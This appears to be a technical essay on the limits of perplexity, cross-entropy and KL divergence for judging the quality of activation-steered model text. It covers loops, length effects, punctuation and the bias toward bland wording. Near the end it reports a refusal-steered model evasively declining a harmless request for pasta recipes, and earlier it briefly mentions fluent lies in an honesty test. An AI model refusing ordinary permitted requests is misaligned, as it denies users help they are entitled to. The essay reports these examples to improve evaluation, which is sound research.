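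Some detectors of AI-written text combine two models' outputs into one score. *DACTYL* (2025) describes one called Binoculars, whose developers wanted to handle text that is improbable only because the prompt is missing, such as a response about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Binoculars divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. An unusual subject should raise both quantities, so the ratio changes less than the perplexity alone. But in a test in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), the ratio distinguished human from machine text with an accuracy of only 50.3%, about the same as guessing. Steering researchers have the original prompts, so they can give them to both models and report the two scores separately.

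## What a low or high score means

The reference cross-entropy of steered text depends on how varied the steered model's writing is and how much it differs from what the reference model would produce. Steering can change both, and the changes can cancel out. A steered model can therefore score as well as the unsteered baseline, or better, even when its writing is worse.

### Entropy plus KL divergence

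Suppose that at some point in a response the steered model gives each possible next token y a probability q(y), while the reference model gives it p(y). If the steered model picks y, that token scores −log p(y). Averaged over the steered model's choices, the score is −Σ q(y) log p(y), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ q(y) log q(y) splits it in two:

−Σ q(y) log p(y) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

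or, in words,

expected cross-entropy = entropy of q + KL(q‖p)

The entropy is zero if the steered model always picks the same token. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the steered model from the reference, is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

Suppose the reference model gives the three tokens in a vocabulary probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The table below shows the expected score, in nats, for the reference model's own choices and for three possible steered models.

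| Model that picks the token | Probabilities | Entropy | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Always picks the first token | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Never picks the first token | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Never picks the third token | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.04 |

The model that always picks the first token and the one that never picks it both have a KL divergence of 0.69 from the reference. Yet one scores 0.35 nats better than the baseline and the other 0.35 nats worse. Their scores differ only because their entropies differ.

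Here q means the probabilities from which the software actually draws, after any temperature or top-p setting. The same goes for the baseline.

### From one token to a whole response

The identity also holds when y is a whole response, because the derivation doesn't depend on y being a single token. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) use a theorem that breaks the divergence between two models' whole texts into next-token divergences. The total is the sum, over every possible beginning of a text, of the KL divergence between the models' next-token probabilities, weighted by the probability that the sampled model writes that beginning. Entropy adds up in the same way. The expected total score of a response is therefore the sum, over its positions, of the steered model's entropy and its divergence from the reference.

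The steered model wrote the beginnings in this sum, so the divergence at position 40 compares how the two models would continue 39 tokens of steered text. If those tokens have already changed the subject to yoga, the reference model assigns high probability to more text about yoga, so most of the divergence probably falls where the subject changes and not on the sentences that follow.

The identity also holds for the per-token average if every response contributes the same number of tokens, as when Herbster and colleagues score the first 50. If lengths vary and researchers average the per-response scores, tokens in short responses count for more, and the identity is exact only for the totals.

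The two models may also get different prompts, as in Herbster and colleagues' honesty test. The divergence is then substantial before any steering, and successful steering should reduce it. In most other studies, both models get the same prompt, so the divergence starts at zero and can only grow.

### Scores below, near and above the baseline

Without steering, the KL divergence is zero, so the expected score differs from the baseline by the change in entropy plus the KL divergence under steering. Since the divergence is never negative, the expected score can fall below the baseline only if steering has lowered the entropy, making the model's writing less varied.

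A score below the baseline can be a warning that the model has become repetitive, whether mildly, by opening every answer with the same stock phrase, or severely, by getting stuck in a loop. Lower entropy can also be harmless, because a model steered toward short factual answers has fewer sensible ways to phrase each one. Sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them would usually show which has happened.

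A score close to the baseline is better evidence of natural text than a very low one, but it doesn't prove that the model is unharmed. In the table, one model never picks the third token, which the reference model picks a quarter of the time. That model's lower entropy reduces its score by 0.35 nats, but its divergence from the reference model raises the score by the same amount, so the score equals the baseline.

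A score above the baseline means that the divergence or the entropy has risen, and either can rise without a loss of fluency. Suppose the three tokens are "Yes", "No" and "Perhaps" at the start of a reply, and steering is meant to stop a model from agreeing with everything. A model that never says "Yes" scores 0.35 nats worse than the baseline on that token, although "No" and "Perhaps" are good openings. Similarly, fluent lies scored badly under Herbster and colleagues' truthful prompt.

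### Why the likeliest text is not the most natural

The idea that text can be too probable is older than activation steering. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of flips is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it. All heads has an average negative log-probability of 0.51 nats per flip, while a normal sequence, with about 60% heads, averages 0.67, which is the coin's entropy. Meister and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same pattern in language models, where the most probable output of a translation model was often an empty string.

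Researchers have proposed that text reads as human-like when its total negative log-probability is close to the model's entropy, and as unnatural when it is far above or below. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write stories from short prompts and used a second model to summarize news articles. They generated text with plain random sampling and with several methods that favor likely tokens to different degrees. Five people rated 200 examples for each method and task on scales from 0 to 7, judging stories on fluency and naturalness. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples.

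Stories by human writers and the machine-written stories that raters ranked highest had negative log-likelihoods close to the entropy. The lowest-ranked machine-written stories tended to be much more probable. This pattern remained after the researchers divided by length, so it was not just due to short texts. Ratings were significantly higher for texts within one standard deviation of the entropy than for other texts.

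This is good evidence that a very low score can accompany poor writing, but we can learn little from it about high scores. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were too improbable to fall within the range, because nearly all the generation methods favored likely text. Meister and colleagues note that extremely improbable text is often incoherent, but they had too few examples to measure how improbable text can get before this happens. Steering can make text much less probable, so we can't use their results to set an upper limit on the scores of steered responses.

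Generative models of other kinds of data have the same problem. They can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to their training data. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore test whether the likelihood of new inputs is typical for the model, instead of whether it is high. This test detected unfamiliar data in several cases known to be difficult.

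A steering study can apply the same idea to its matched baseline. If unsteered responses average 0.75 nats with a standard deviation of 0.10, the mean of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.01. A steered mean of 0.65 is then as clear a departure from the baseline as 0.85, and deserves the same attention.

The relationship between likelihood and quality can also reverse when scores are averaged. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied a Llama 2 model trained on human preferences. They drew 2,000 responses with each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. They rated each response with a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, and measured its likelihood under the version of Llama from before the preference training. Likelier responses tended to get higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.38),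 but when the researchers resampled the responses into large sets and averaged each set, those with higher average likelihood tended to have lower average ratings (a correlation of −0.93).

Tan and colleagues derive this reversal from a property of preference training. A response's log-probability under the trained model equals its log-probability under the earlier model, plus a constant multiple of its reward, plus another constant. Large samples of responses from the trained model nearly all have about the same average log-probability under that model, so a sample with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-probability under the earlier model.

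Steering researchers usually compare settings by their average scores, so the setting with the better responses could have the worse average. The parallel with steering is loose, though, because the sets in this experiment differed only in how the software sampled from one model. The experiment also used a reward model's predictions rather than human ratings.

### Errors that barely change the average

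A good average score can include a serious mistake even when nothing is wrong with the model's entropy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones.

The proof assumes that a model can confidently copy some string at any length. In most current model designs, changing one token among thousands hardly affects the output probabilities, so if one digit in a very long version of that string is changed, the model still writes the original. The penalty for that one wrong digit is finite, because the software keeps probabilities above a tiny minimum, and dividing by the length shrinks it toward zero. If the model is almost certain of every other digit, its cross-entropy on the correct answer is close to zero even though its copy is wrong.

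Veličković and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a small model trained only to copy and, with noisier results, with Gemma 3 4B. They compared strings of zeros with strings of zeros ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final one collapsed, while the average scores for the two kinds of string moved closer together.

Steered text can contain the same kind of error. A missing "not" or a wrong dose may reverse the meaning of a 300-token answer while adding only a few hundredths of a nat to its average negative log-likelihood per token. The theorem guarantees that such cases exist for the copying task but doesn't establish how common they are in ordinary prose. Checking the most improbable tokens in each response, as well as the average, would catch some of these errors.

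Perplexity also depends on confidence, so a less accurate model can have the lower perplexity. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gives its chosen answers a fixed probability. The first is right 70% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.6, so its average cross-entropy on the correct answers is 0.63 nats. The second is right 80% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 0.99. Its average is 0.93 nats, because each mistake has a cross-entropy of 4.6 nats.

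Veličković and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings as long as those in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the copies, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate. On strings of 128 digits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

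This result matters more for choosing a reference model than for comparing texts under one reference model. A model with lower perplexity on ordinary prose is not necessarily better for judging steered text, which may be quite unlike anything in its training data.

### Estimating the divergence directly

Researchers can remove the entropy term by subtracting the steered model's own log-probabilities. They compute log q(y) − log p(y) for each steered response y, then average over responses to estimate KL(q‖p). In the three-token example, the model that always picks the first token gets log 1 − log 0.5, and the one that never picks it gets log 0.5 − log 0.25. Both equal 0.69, so the two models now score as equally far from the reference.

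To estimate the KL divergence between the steered and reference models by averaging log probability ratios, researchers need the steered model's probability for every token it wrote. They can save these probabilities during generation or run the steered model over the finished text again, with the intervention on and the original prompt in place. The probabilities must also reflect the sampling settings. Suppose the reference model gives the first of three tokens a probability of 0.5, steering changes the three probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and greedy decoding picks the first token every time. If researchers use 0.4 as the steered model's probability, each token gives log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. The average is then also −0.22, which can't be a KL divergence because a KL divergence is never negative. The correct probability is 1, because greedy decoding always picks that token.

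Even with the right probabilities, the estimate is noisy. It is negative for any response that is likelier under the reference than under the steered model, and an average over few responses can be negative too. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the full divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position, instead of using only the sampled token. Their estimate is never negative, has the same expected value as the simple one and varies no more. It adds little computing time because both models already calculate probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In a test comparing GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning for positive film reviews, both methods gave an average divergence of 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple estimate and 0.11 for theirs.

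The divergence still misses some problems. Once a response has repeated a phrase a few times, both models assign high probability to repeating it again, so each further repetition adds almost nothing to the divergence. Loss of variety in general adds little. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for language models, points out that KL(q‖p) penalizes a model for writing things that are unlikely under the reference but not for leaving out valid options. Suppose steering restricts a model to responses that make up one tenth of the reference's probability and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. The divergence is then log 10, or 2.3 nats, for the whole response. Over 50 tokens this is 0.046 nats per token, which is easy to miss. The divergence also doesn't distinguish intended changes from damage, since both move the model away from the reference.

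Reversing the direction of the KL divergence makes it more sensitive to missing options. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses KL(p‖q), which weights each token by its probability under the unsteered model. This divergence becomes very large when the steered model almost never picks a token that the unsteered model often picks. In the three-token example, it would be infinite for all three steered models, because each gives at least one normal choice a probability of zero.

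Hao and colleagues ran a closely related test, in which a steered model scored the unsteered model's answers. The expected score is the entropy of p plus KL(p‖q). The answers and their entropy stay the same at every steering strength. If the answers are sampled without temperature or top-p adjustments, any increase in the score is therefore an increase in divergence. But this direction can miss occasional nonsense from the steered model, as long as that model still gives normal answers a reasonable probability. The two directions therefore work best together, and *ARMOR* tracks both during training for a similar reason.

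### The same divergence as a penalty in training

Developers have used KL(q‖p) to keep language models fluent since well before anyone scored steered text this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to get a high predicted reward. The model in training is called the policy. A copy from before this stage serves as the reference policy, and training maximizes

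expected reward − β × KL(policy‖reference policy)

where β sets how much the divergence counts. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, software usually estimates the penalty token by token from the difference in log-probabilities, the same quantity that the log-ratio estimate uses for steered text.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They had people judge only the style and explicitly relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In one set of runs, they adjusted β to hold the divergence near 8 nats over a 24-token continuation, or about a third of a nat per token. Letting the model move further from the reference raised the reward "at the cost of less natural samples".

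*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that, without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward model. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β), then rescales them to add up to one. If the third token in the earlier example has a reward of 1 and the others 0, a β of 1 changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.35, 0.17 and 0.48. With a β of 0.1, the third token gets more than 99.9% of the probability.

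In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) split the penalty into the same two parts as the identity. The first part rewards the policy for tokens that are likely under the reference model, which keeps its replies realistic. The second rewards entropy, because dialogue models otherwise tend to repeat a few dull replies. The reference cross-entropy corresponds only to the first part. In the three-token example, a model trained to minimize cross-entropy alone would learn to pick the first token every time, while one trained to minimize the full divergence would match the reference. Picking the steering setting with the lowest cross-entropy carries the same risk of repetitive text, on a smaller scale.

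The full penalty doesn't always prevent a collapse either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes training that rewarded a model for its own certainty. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a KL penalty with a small weight (0.005) delayed the collapse toward low-entropy output but did not stop it. A larger weight might have done more, but *ARMOR* found that a very large one opposes every change in the policy, including useful ones.

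A large divergence can also be harmless. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large projects that trained models to reason without a KL penalty. Researchers on one project argued that there is no need to suppress a large divergence from the initial model if it supports better reasoning. Such training typically rewards answers that software can check, so it depends less on the reference model to keep the output sensible. Steering has no comparable check on its output, so a large divergence is a stronger reason to read the responses.

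## Effects of repetition, length and punctuation

A steered response that keeps repeating itself can score better than a well-written one. Length and punctuation also change the score, although neither has much to do with how well a text reads.

### Why loops score well

Once a phrase has appeared in a text, the reference model assigns a high probability to its repetition, so each further copy adds little to the total negative log-likelihood. Suppose a response starts with an odd ten-token phrase that averages 4 nats per token, a perplexity of about 55. The steered model then repeats the phrase four times, at an average of only 0.1 nats per token. The total is 40 + 4 = 44 nats over 50 tokens, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.88 nats per token and a perplexity of about 2.4. After another five copies, the cross-entropy falls to 0.49. This would be lower than an unsteered baseline of 0.75, even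 though the response contains nothing but one odd phrase. In the terms of the last section, entropy and KL divergence are both close to zero once both models assign high probability to the same next token.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly repeated text becomes predictable. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and gave a 750-million-parameter model 100 copies of each in a row. After a single repetition, over 90% of tokens had a higher probability than the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then leveled off. This happened even with the random strings, but the probabilities rose faster and higher for sentences that were fairly probable to begin with. A loop of ordinary words will therefore usually score better than a loop of gibberish.

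The same happens in larger models. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) tested two model families, one ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and found that repeating a sentence ten times made it much more probable in every model.

Language models assign high likelihood to repetitive text partly because of a copying mechanism that *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes. Some components of a language model, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This is useful in normal text, where names and technical terms recur, but it works just as well on text that repeats in a loop. Researchers still disagree about why models fall into loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes one camp that blames repetition in the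 training data and another that blames copying circuits in the trained network.

The problem was known in text generation long before anyone scored steered text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, then computed the perplexity of these continuations under the same model. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. Beam search, one of the methods they compared, keeps several partial texts at once and looks for the most probable one overall.

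| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share of passages that loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-p sampling at 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the full probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The methods that search for probable text had by far the lowest perplexity and the most loops. Sampling from the full probabilities almost never looped, but it often produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues therefore argue that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text, rather than the lowest possible.

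### Loops in steered text

Bhalla and colleagues planned to use perplexity as a second measure of quality alongside their coherence grades, but they report in an appendix that the two did not agree. They suspected that repetition was the cause. Even their 30-token responses were long enough to repeat a phrase such as "the one and only" over and over. They concluded that the perplexity results were not very meaningful.

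*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a study of whether steering could leave a hidden mark that identifies text as machine-written. One experiment steered a small Qwen model toward formal language, then used the unsteered model to calculate the ratio of the steered responses' perplexity to that of unsteered responses. At steering strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.84 and then 0.72. At 0.6 it rose to 1.15, and one response in ten had collapsed into a loop, such as repetitions of "singular and singularly".

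A researcher who accepted perplexity up to about 15% above the baseline would have kept this last setting. Scoring with Llama 3.1 8B instead would not have helped, since it gave a ratio of 1.13. The ratio also presumably equals 1 at some strength between 0.4 and 0.6, where perplexity would look normal whatever the text was like.

Some loops score poorly, though. At the highest steering strengths, Pletenev often got empty or repetitive text with more than ten times the baseline perplexity. Loops of very improbable tokens may partly explain this, since repetition raised their probability less in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

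### Adding repetition to good text

Steering changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score is due to repetition. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of repetition by adding it to existing text. They took 2,786 passages of 3 to 481 tokens (87 on average) from WikiText-2, which draws on Wikipedia articles that editors had selected for quality. They then repeated the last few tokens of each passage and computed the perplexity of the result with GPT-2 Large.

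| Repeated part | Extra copies | Mean perplexity | Share of passages with higher perplexity than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412 | – |
| Last token | 1 | 235 | 70% |
| Last token | 9 | 36 | 0.5% |
| Last 5 tokens | 1 | 50 | 39% |
| Last 5 tokens | 9 | 10 | 0% |
| Last 10 tokens | 1 | 36 | 2% |
| Last 10 tokens | 12 | 5 | 0% |

In the second row, mean perplexity fell by 43% even though perplexity rose for 70% of the passages. This is probably because a few passages with enormous perplexities dominate the mean (the standard deviation was 3,546), and an extra token can lower their perplexity a lot. The score therefore usually penalizes a single doubled word, but not longer repetition or a repeated phrase.

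In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on 1,000 longer Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each. They added copies of each paragraph's last four tokens to its end. Perplexity under GPT-2 Large fell from 21.8 to 15.5 with 10 copies, 10.7 with 20 and 8.1 with 30. If the 120 tokens in 30 copies added nothing to the total negative log-likelihood, averaging the original total over 376 tokens would give a perplexity of about 8.2, so the copies must have added almost nothing.

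He and colleagues also showed that nonsense text can get a low perplexity without repeating in a loop. They joined randomly chosen common four-word sequences, such as "in the middle of", into long, meaningless strings. Strings built from the ten most common sequences had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs in the same test. With the 100 most common sequences, perplexity was still only 18.2. The last word of each sequence is easy to predict from the words just before it, which is enough to keep the average low.

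### Short and long responses

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, show how strongly total log-probability can favor short texts. They translated 2,169 English sentences into German using a search method they developed, which is guaranteed to find the translation with the highest total probability under the model. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. Ordinary search methods gave sensible translations only because they failed to find the most probable one.

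When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still less than half as long as the source. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens restored normal lengths, but the translations with the highest average were slightly worse than those from ordinary beam search without this division.

The per-token average has the opposite bias, because the first tokens of a text have the least context and make up most of a short text. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, while the values were fairly stable above 100 tokens. In one of their examples, two 17-token sentences about the Great Fire of Rome have perplexities of 62.8 and 65.7 when scored separately, but 31.9 when scored together. With the first sentence as context, the second sentence's average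 negative log-likelihood must have dropped from about 4.2 nats per token to 2.8.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for steering studies. Some of the short passages were section headings surrounded by equals signs, and such headings are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to length. A reference model that reads the prompt also has some context for the first token of a response, so short responses should be affected less than these isolated passages were.

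An average can also favor a text that is far too long. He and colleagues tested a metric that rates a summary by its average log-probability given the article. When they submitted the entire article as its own summary, it scored higher (−0.37 per token) than the human summary (−1.38). With total log-probability, the human summary scored higher (−83, against −166 for the article). They do not recommend totals either, since these would favor summaries that are too short.

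### Punctuation

When Wang and colleagues removed the final punctuation mark from each text, mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280. Removing all punctuation raised it to 690. Removing only the final mark raised the perplexity of a heading about escalating violence from 953 to 1,871, but lowered that of a sentence about using no unnecessary words from 140 to 107. WikiText puts a space before each full stop, which is unusual elsewhere, so the full stop in that sentence may itself have been improbable.

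These examples are only about a dozen tokens long. In a response of several hundred tokens, one missing mark hardly matters, but steering can change punctuation throughout, such as by turning paragraphs into bullet points or dropping commas. To measure how much punctuation contributes, researchers can leave it in the text but average only over the other tokens. If most of the gap between steered and unsteered responses disappears, punctuation is probably the main cause. Some of its effect will remain in the average, because a missing comma can also make the next word less probable.

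### Remedies and their limits

Herbster and colleagues scored the first 50 tokens of every response. Scoring the same number of tokens controls for length, but a short window misses later loops. A long window excludes every response shorter than the window, which can bias the comparison if steering makes the model stop early. Equal windows also don't correct for repetition inside the window, so the 50-token loop in the first example would still score 0.88 nats.

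Repetition therefore needs a measure of its own. A common choice is the n-gram repetition rate, where an n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens or words:

repetition rate = 1 − (number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams)

The 50-token loop contains 47 four-token sequences. If the phrase consists of ten different tokens, only ten of those sequences are distinct, so the repetition rate is 0.79. The Wikipedia paragraphs that He and colleagues used had a rate of 0.007 before they added any repetition.

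Steering studies have set different limits on repetition. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) sets the limit at 0.2 for four-token sequences and 0.3 for pairs. Pletenev excludes a steering setting if more than 5% of its responses are empty or have fewer than half of their four-word sequences unique. This rule removed two Qwen settings, including the one with a perplexity ratio of 1.15. Mild loops can still pass such limits. In He and colleagues' test, paragraphs with ten extra copies of their last four tokens had an average repetition rate of only 0.165, although any reader would notice the repetition. Near-copies that change a word each time can also pass, while a recipe or a song with a refrain may have a high rate for good reason.

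The repetition rate also tends to rise with length, since a long text has more chances to reuse a phrase. To avoid this, *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) computes the rate within windows of 128 tokens and averages the results. But this method can't detect a loop that takes more than 128 tokens to repeat.

An example from *Hacking Generative Perplexity* by Franca and Tong (2026) shows how repetition could give nonsense a low perplexity. They repeated a list of the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages until the text was 1,024 tokens long. Its perplexity was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text. If the repeated parts added nothing to the total negative log-likelihood, the first pass through the list could average 7.6 nats per token, a perplexity of about 2,000, and the whole text would still score 19.6. The four-token repetition rate is about 0.61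 over the full text but zero within any 128 tokens, because the list repeats only every 400 tokens.

The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, is even simpler to compute. Counting tokens as words, it is 0.2 for the 50-token loop. It also depends on length, because words such as "the" recur and new words become rarer as a text gets longer. A good 400-word answer will usually have a lower ratio than a good 50-word answer, so ratios are comparable only between texts with the same number of words. Word order does not affect the ratio. Franca and Tong's text has a ratio of 0.39, which is probably not unusual for its length.

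Unigram entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over the vocabulary it uses, has similar weaknesses. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), repetitive text could get a good perplexity, so researchers began to report unigram entropy for diffusion language models, which revise many positions of a text in parallel. But Franca and Tong's nonsense text scored as more varied than real web text (5.93 nats against 5.48).

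Scoring each block of ten tokens separately would reveal the 50-token loop, because the first block averages 4 nats per token and each later block only 0.1. But fewer responses are long enough to reach the later blocks. A block can also be very predictable without being a loop, such as when a response quotes its own earlier text or fills in a fixed format.

The reference model should normally have the earlier text in its context when it scores a later block. Without that context, the first copy in each block would be as improbable as the original phrase, which would expose some loops. But good text would also score worse, for the same reason that the two sentences about Rome did when Wang and colleagues separated them. A loop of one or two words would still score well, because most of its copies would follow earlier copies in the same block.

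*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines repetition and perplexity into one score, where higher is better. It squares the share of word pairs that are different and divides by the logarithm of perplexity. The ten-token phrase on its own scores 0.25 and the 50-token loop scores 0.05, so the formula ranks them correctly. But if two texts repeat equally few word pairs, the more predictable one always scores higher. The formula therefore can't detect text that is too predictable for reasons other than repetition. When the score changes, it is also hard to tell whether repetition or perplexity caused it.

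All these measures score each response separately, so they can't show that a steered model gives nearly the same answer to every prompt. *Open CDLM* (2026) gives an example in which several texts were the same article with different names and numbers. Perplexity was 25% lower than normal, while unigram entropy fell by only 0.1%. Franca and Tong therefore also measured the overlap in short word sequences between each text and the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. One diffusion model had a perplexity of 19.3, close to that of real web text, but its overlap was 0.545, compared with 0.050 for the real text. Similar prompts normally produce some overlap, so researchers studying steering should compare the overlap between steered responses with that between unsteered responses to the same prompts.

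## Plain wording against vivid wording

A response can score well because its wording is plain. Common words and general statements are fairly probable in almost any context. A name, a number, an image or an unusual pairing of words is usually one choice among many, so each has a low probability. Repetition rates can't detect this bias, because a bland answer may never repeat a phrase. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* treats perplexity as a proxy for how conventional a text is, which is not the same as how good it is.

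### Why a good sentence can score badly

Macocco and colleagues list five short texts with their perplexity under OLMo2-13B. The table below adds the cross-entropy.

| Text | Perplexity | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 | 1.46 |
| Two simple sentences about carrots as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 | 1.64 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and its 9,787,426 inhabitants | 14.41 | 2.67 |
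| A story opening about a young rabbit with velvety black eyes that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 2.86 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 3.92 |

The meaningless loop has the best score, and a well-formed question has the worst, with nearly ten times the perplexity of the simple carrot passage.

Most words in the carrot passage are easy to predict from the ones before. After "a good source of", the next word is likely to be a nutrient, and after "vitamin", one of a few letters. The population of London is much harder to predict. If the tokenizer splits the number into "9", "787" and "426", a model that hasn't learned the figure can give each three-digit group a probability of little more than one in a thousand, which is a surprisal of about 6.9 nats. "About ten million" would tell most readers the same thing with much less surprisal. In the story opening, "velvety" is a sensible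 word for a rabbit's eyes, but so are dozens of others, and the probability is divided among them.

Macocco and colleagues give only the average for the question about the carrot. The token probabilities below are invented, but they produce almost the same perplexity (50.1).

| Token | Probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| is | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| the | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| sound | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
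| of | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| the | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| carrot | 0.00001 | 11.51 |
| ? | 0.9 | 0.11 |

"Carrot" alone accounts for more than a third of the total. If the last noun were "ocean", with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would fall to about 21. Macocco and colleagues also blame the question's short length, which provides little context.

This bias counted against one of the methods in their study, which was to fine-tune models on sentences about each concept. The fine-tuned models' text was often complex and original. Asked to describe a sound, with socks as the concept, one model wrote of rustling fabric "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". This style tended to give the fine-tuned models' text a higher perplexity, even though it was not less fluent. The effect was strongest in instruction-tuned models, whose responses were shorter but used a richer vocabulary. This is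 one reason perplexity did not track fluency in that study.

### Improbable wording is not always vivid

We can't fix the bias by preferring high scores, because most improbable phrases are not good writing. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers read about 100 passages of fiction, half by human authors and half by language models. A marked expression counted as creative if the writers judged that it was original, made sense on its own and made sense in context. The researchers calculated perplexity from how often word sequences occurred in the models' training data, not from a model's own probabilities.

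A one-standard-deviation increase in log perplexity roughly doubled the odds that a writer found an expression creative. But about 91% of the judgments on the most improbable quarter of expressions were negative. One writer rejected GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which was highly improbable and made no sense in context. Creative writing can also use very ordinary words. "Even when you're here, you're not here" had one of the lowest perplexities in the collection, and a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity.

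*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) describes an earlier test in which BERT, an older language model, tended to assign lower probabilities to new metaphors but did not clearly separate them from nonsense. The lower probabilities may partly reflect rare words. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) found that word frequency predicted novelty ratings better than language models' probabilities did.

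The bias also appears outside fiction. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) compared the perplexity of 8,005 conference papers with their reviews. Award-winning papers had higher perplexity than the rest, and ratings rose with perplexity, although the correlation could be as low as 0.03. Reviewers at least did not prefer the more predictable papers.

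### How an evasive answer can win

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) gives an example of an answer that steering made evasive. Asked for three easy pasta recipes, the unsteered model named cacio e pepe, aglio e olio and a tomato and basil pasta, and listed some of the ingredients. With a standard steering vector for refusal, the model replied that it should be careful about recommending specific recipes because dietary needs vary.

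Suppose both answers are 40 tokens long. In the recipe answer, ten tokens for dishes and ingredients have a surprisal of 3 nats each and the other thirty have 0.3 each, for an average of 0.98. A refusal is unlikely here under the reference model, so the first five tokens of the evasive answer total 8 nats. The warnings that follow are easy to predict. If the remaining 35 tokens have 0.5 nats each, the average is 0.64, and choosing the answer with the lower score means choosing the refusal. If the reference model were given the answer without the question, as in the study by Pan and colleagues, the refusal would probably have an even larger advantage, because its opening would be less surprising.

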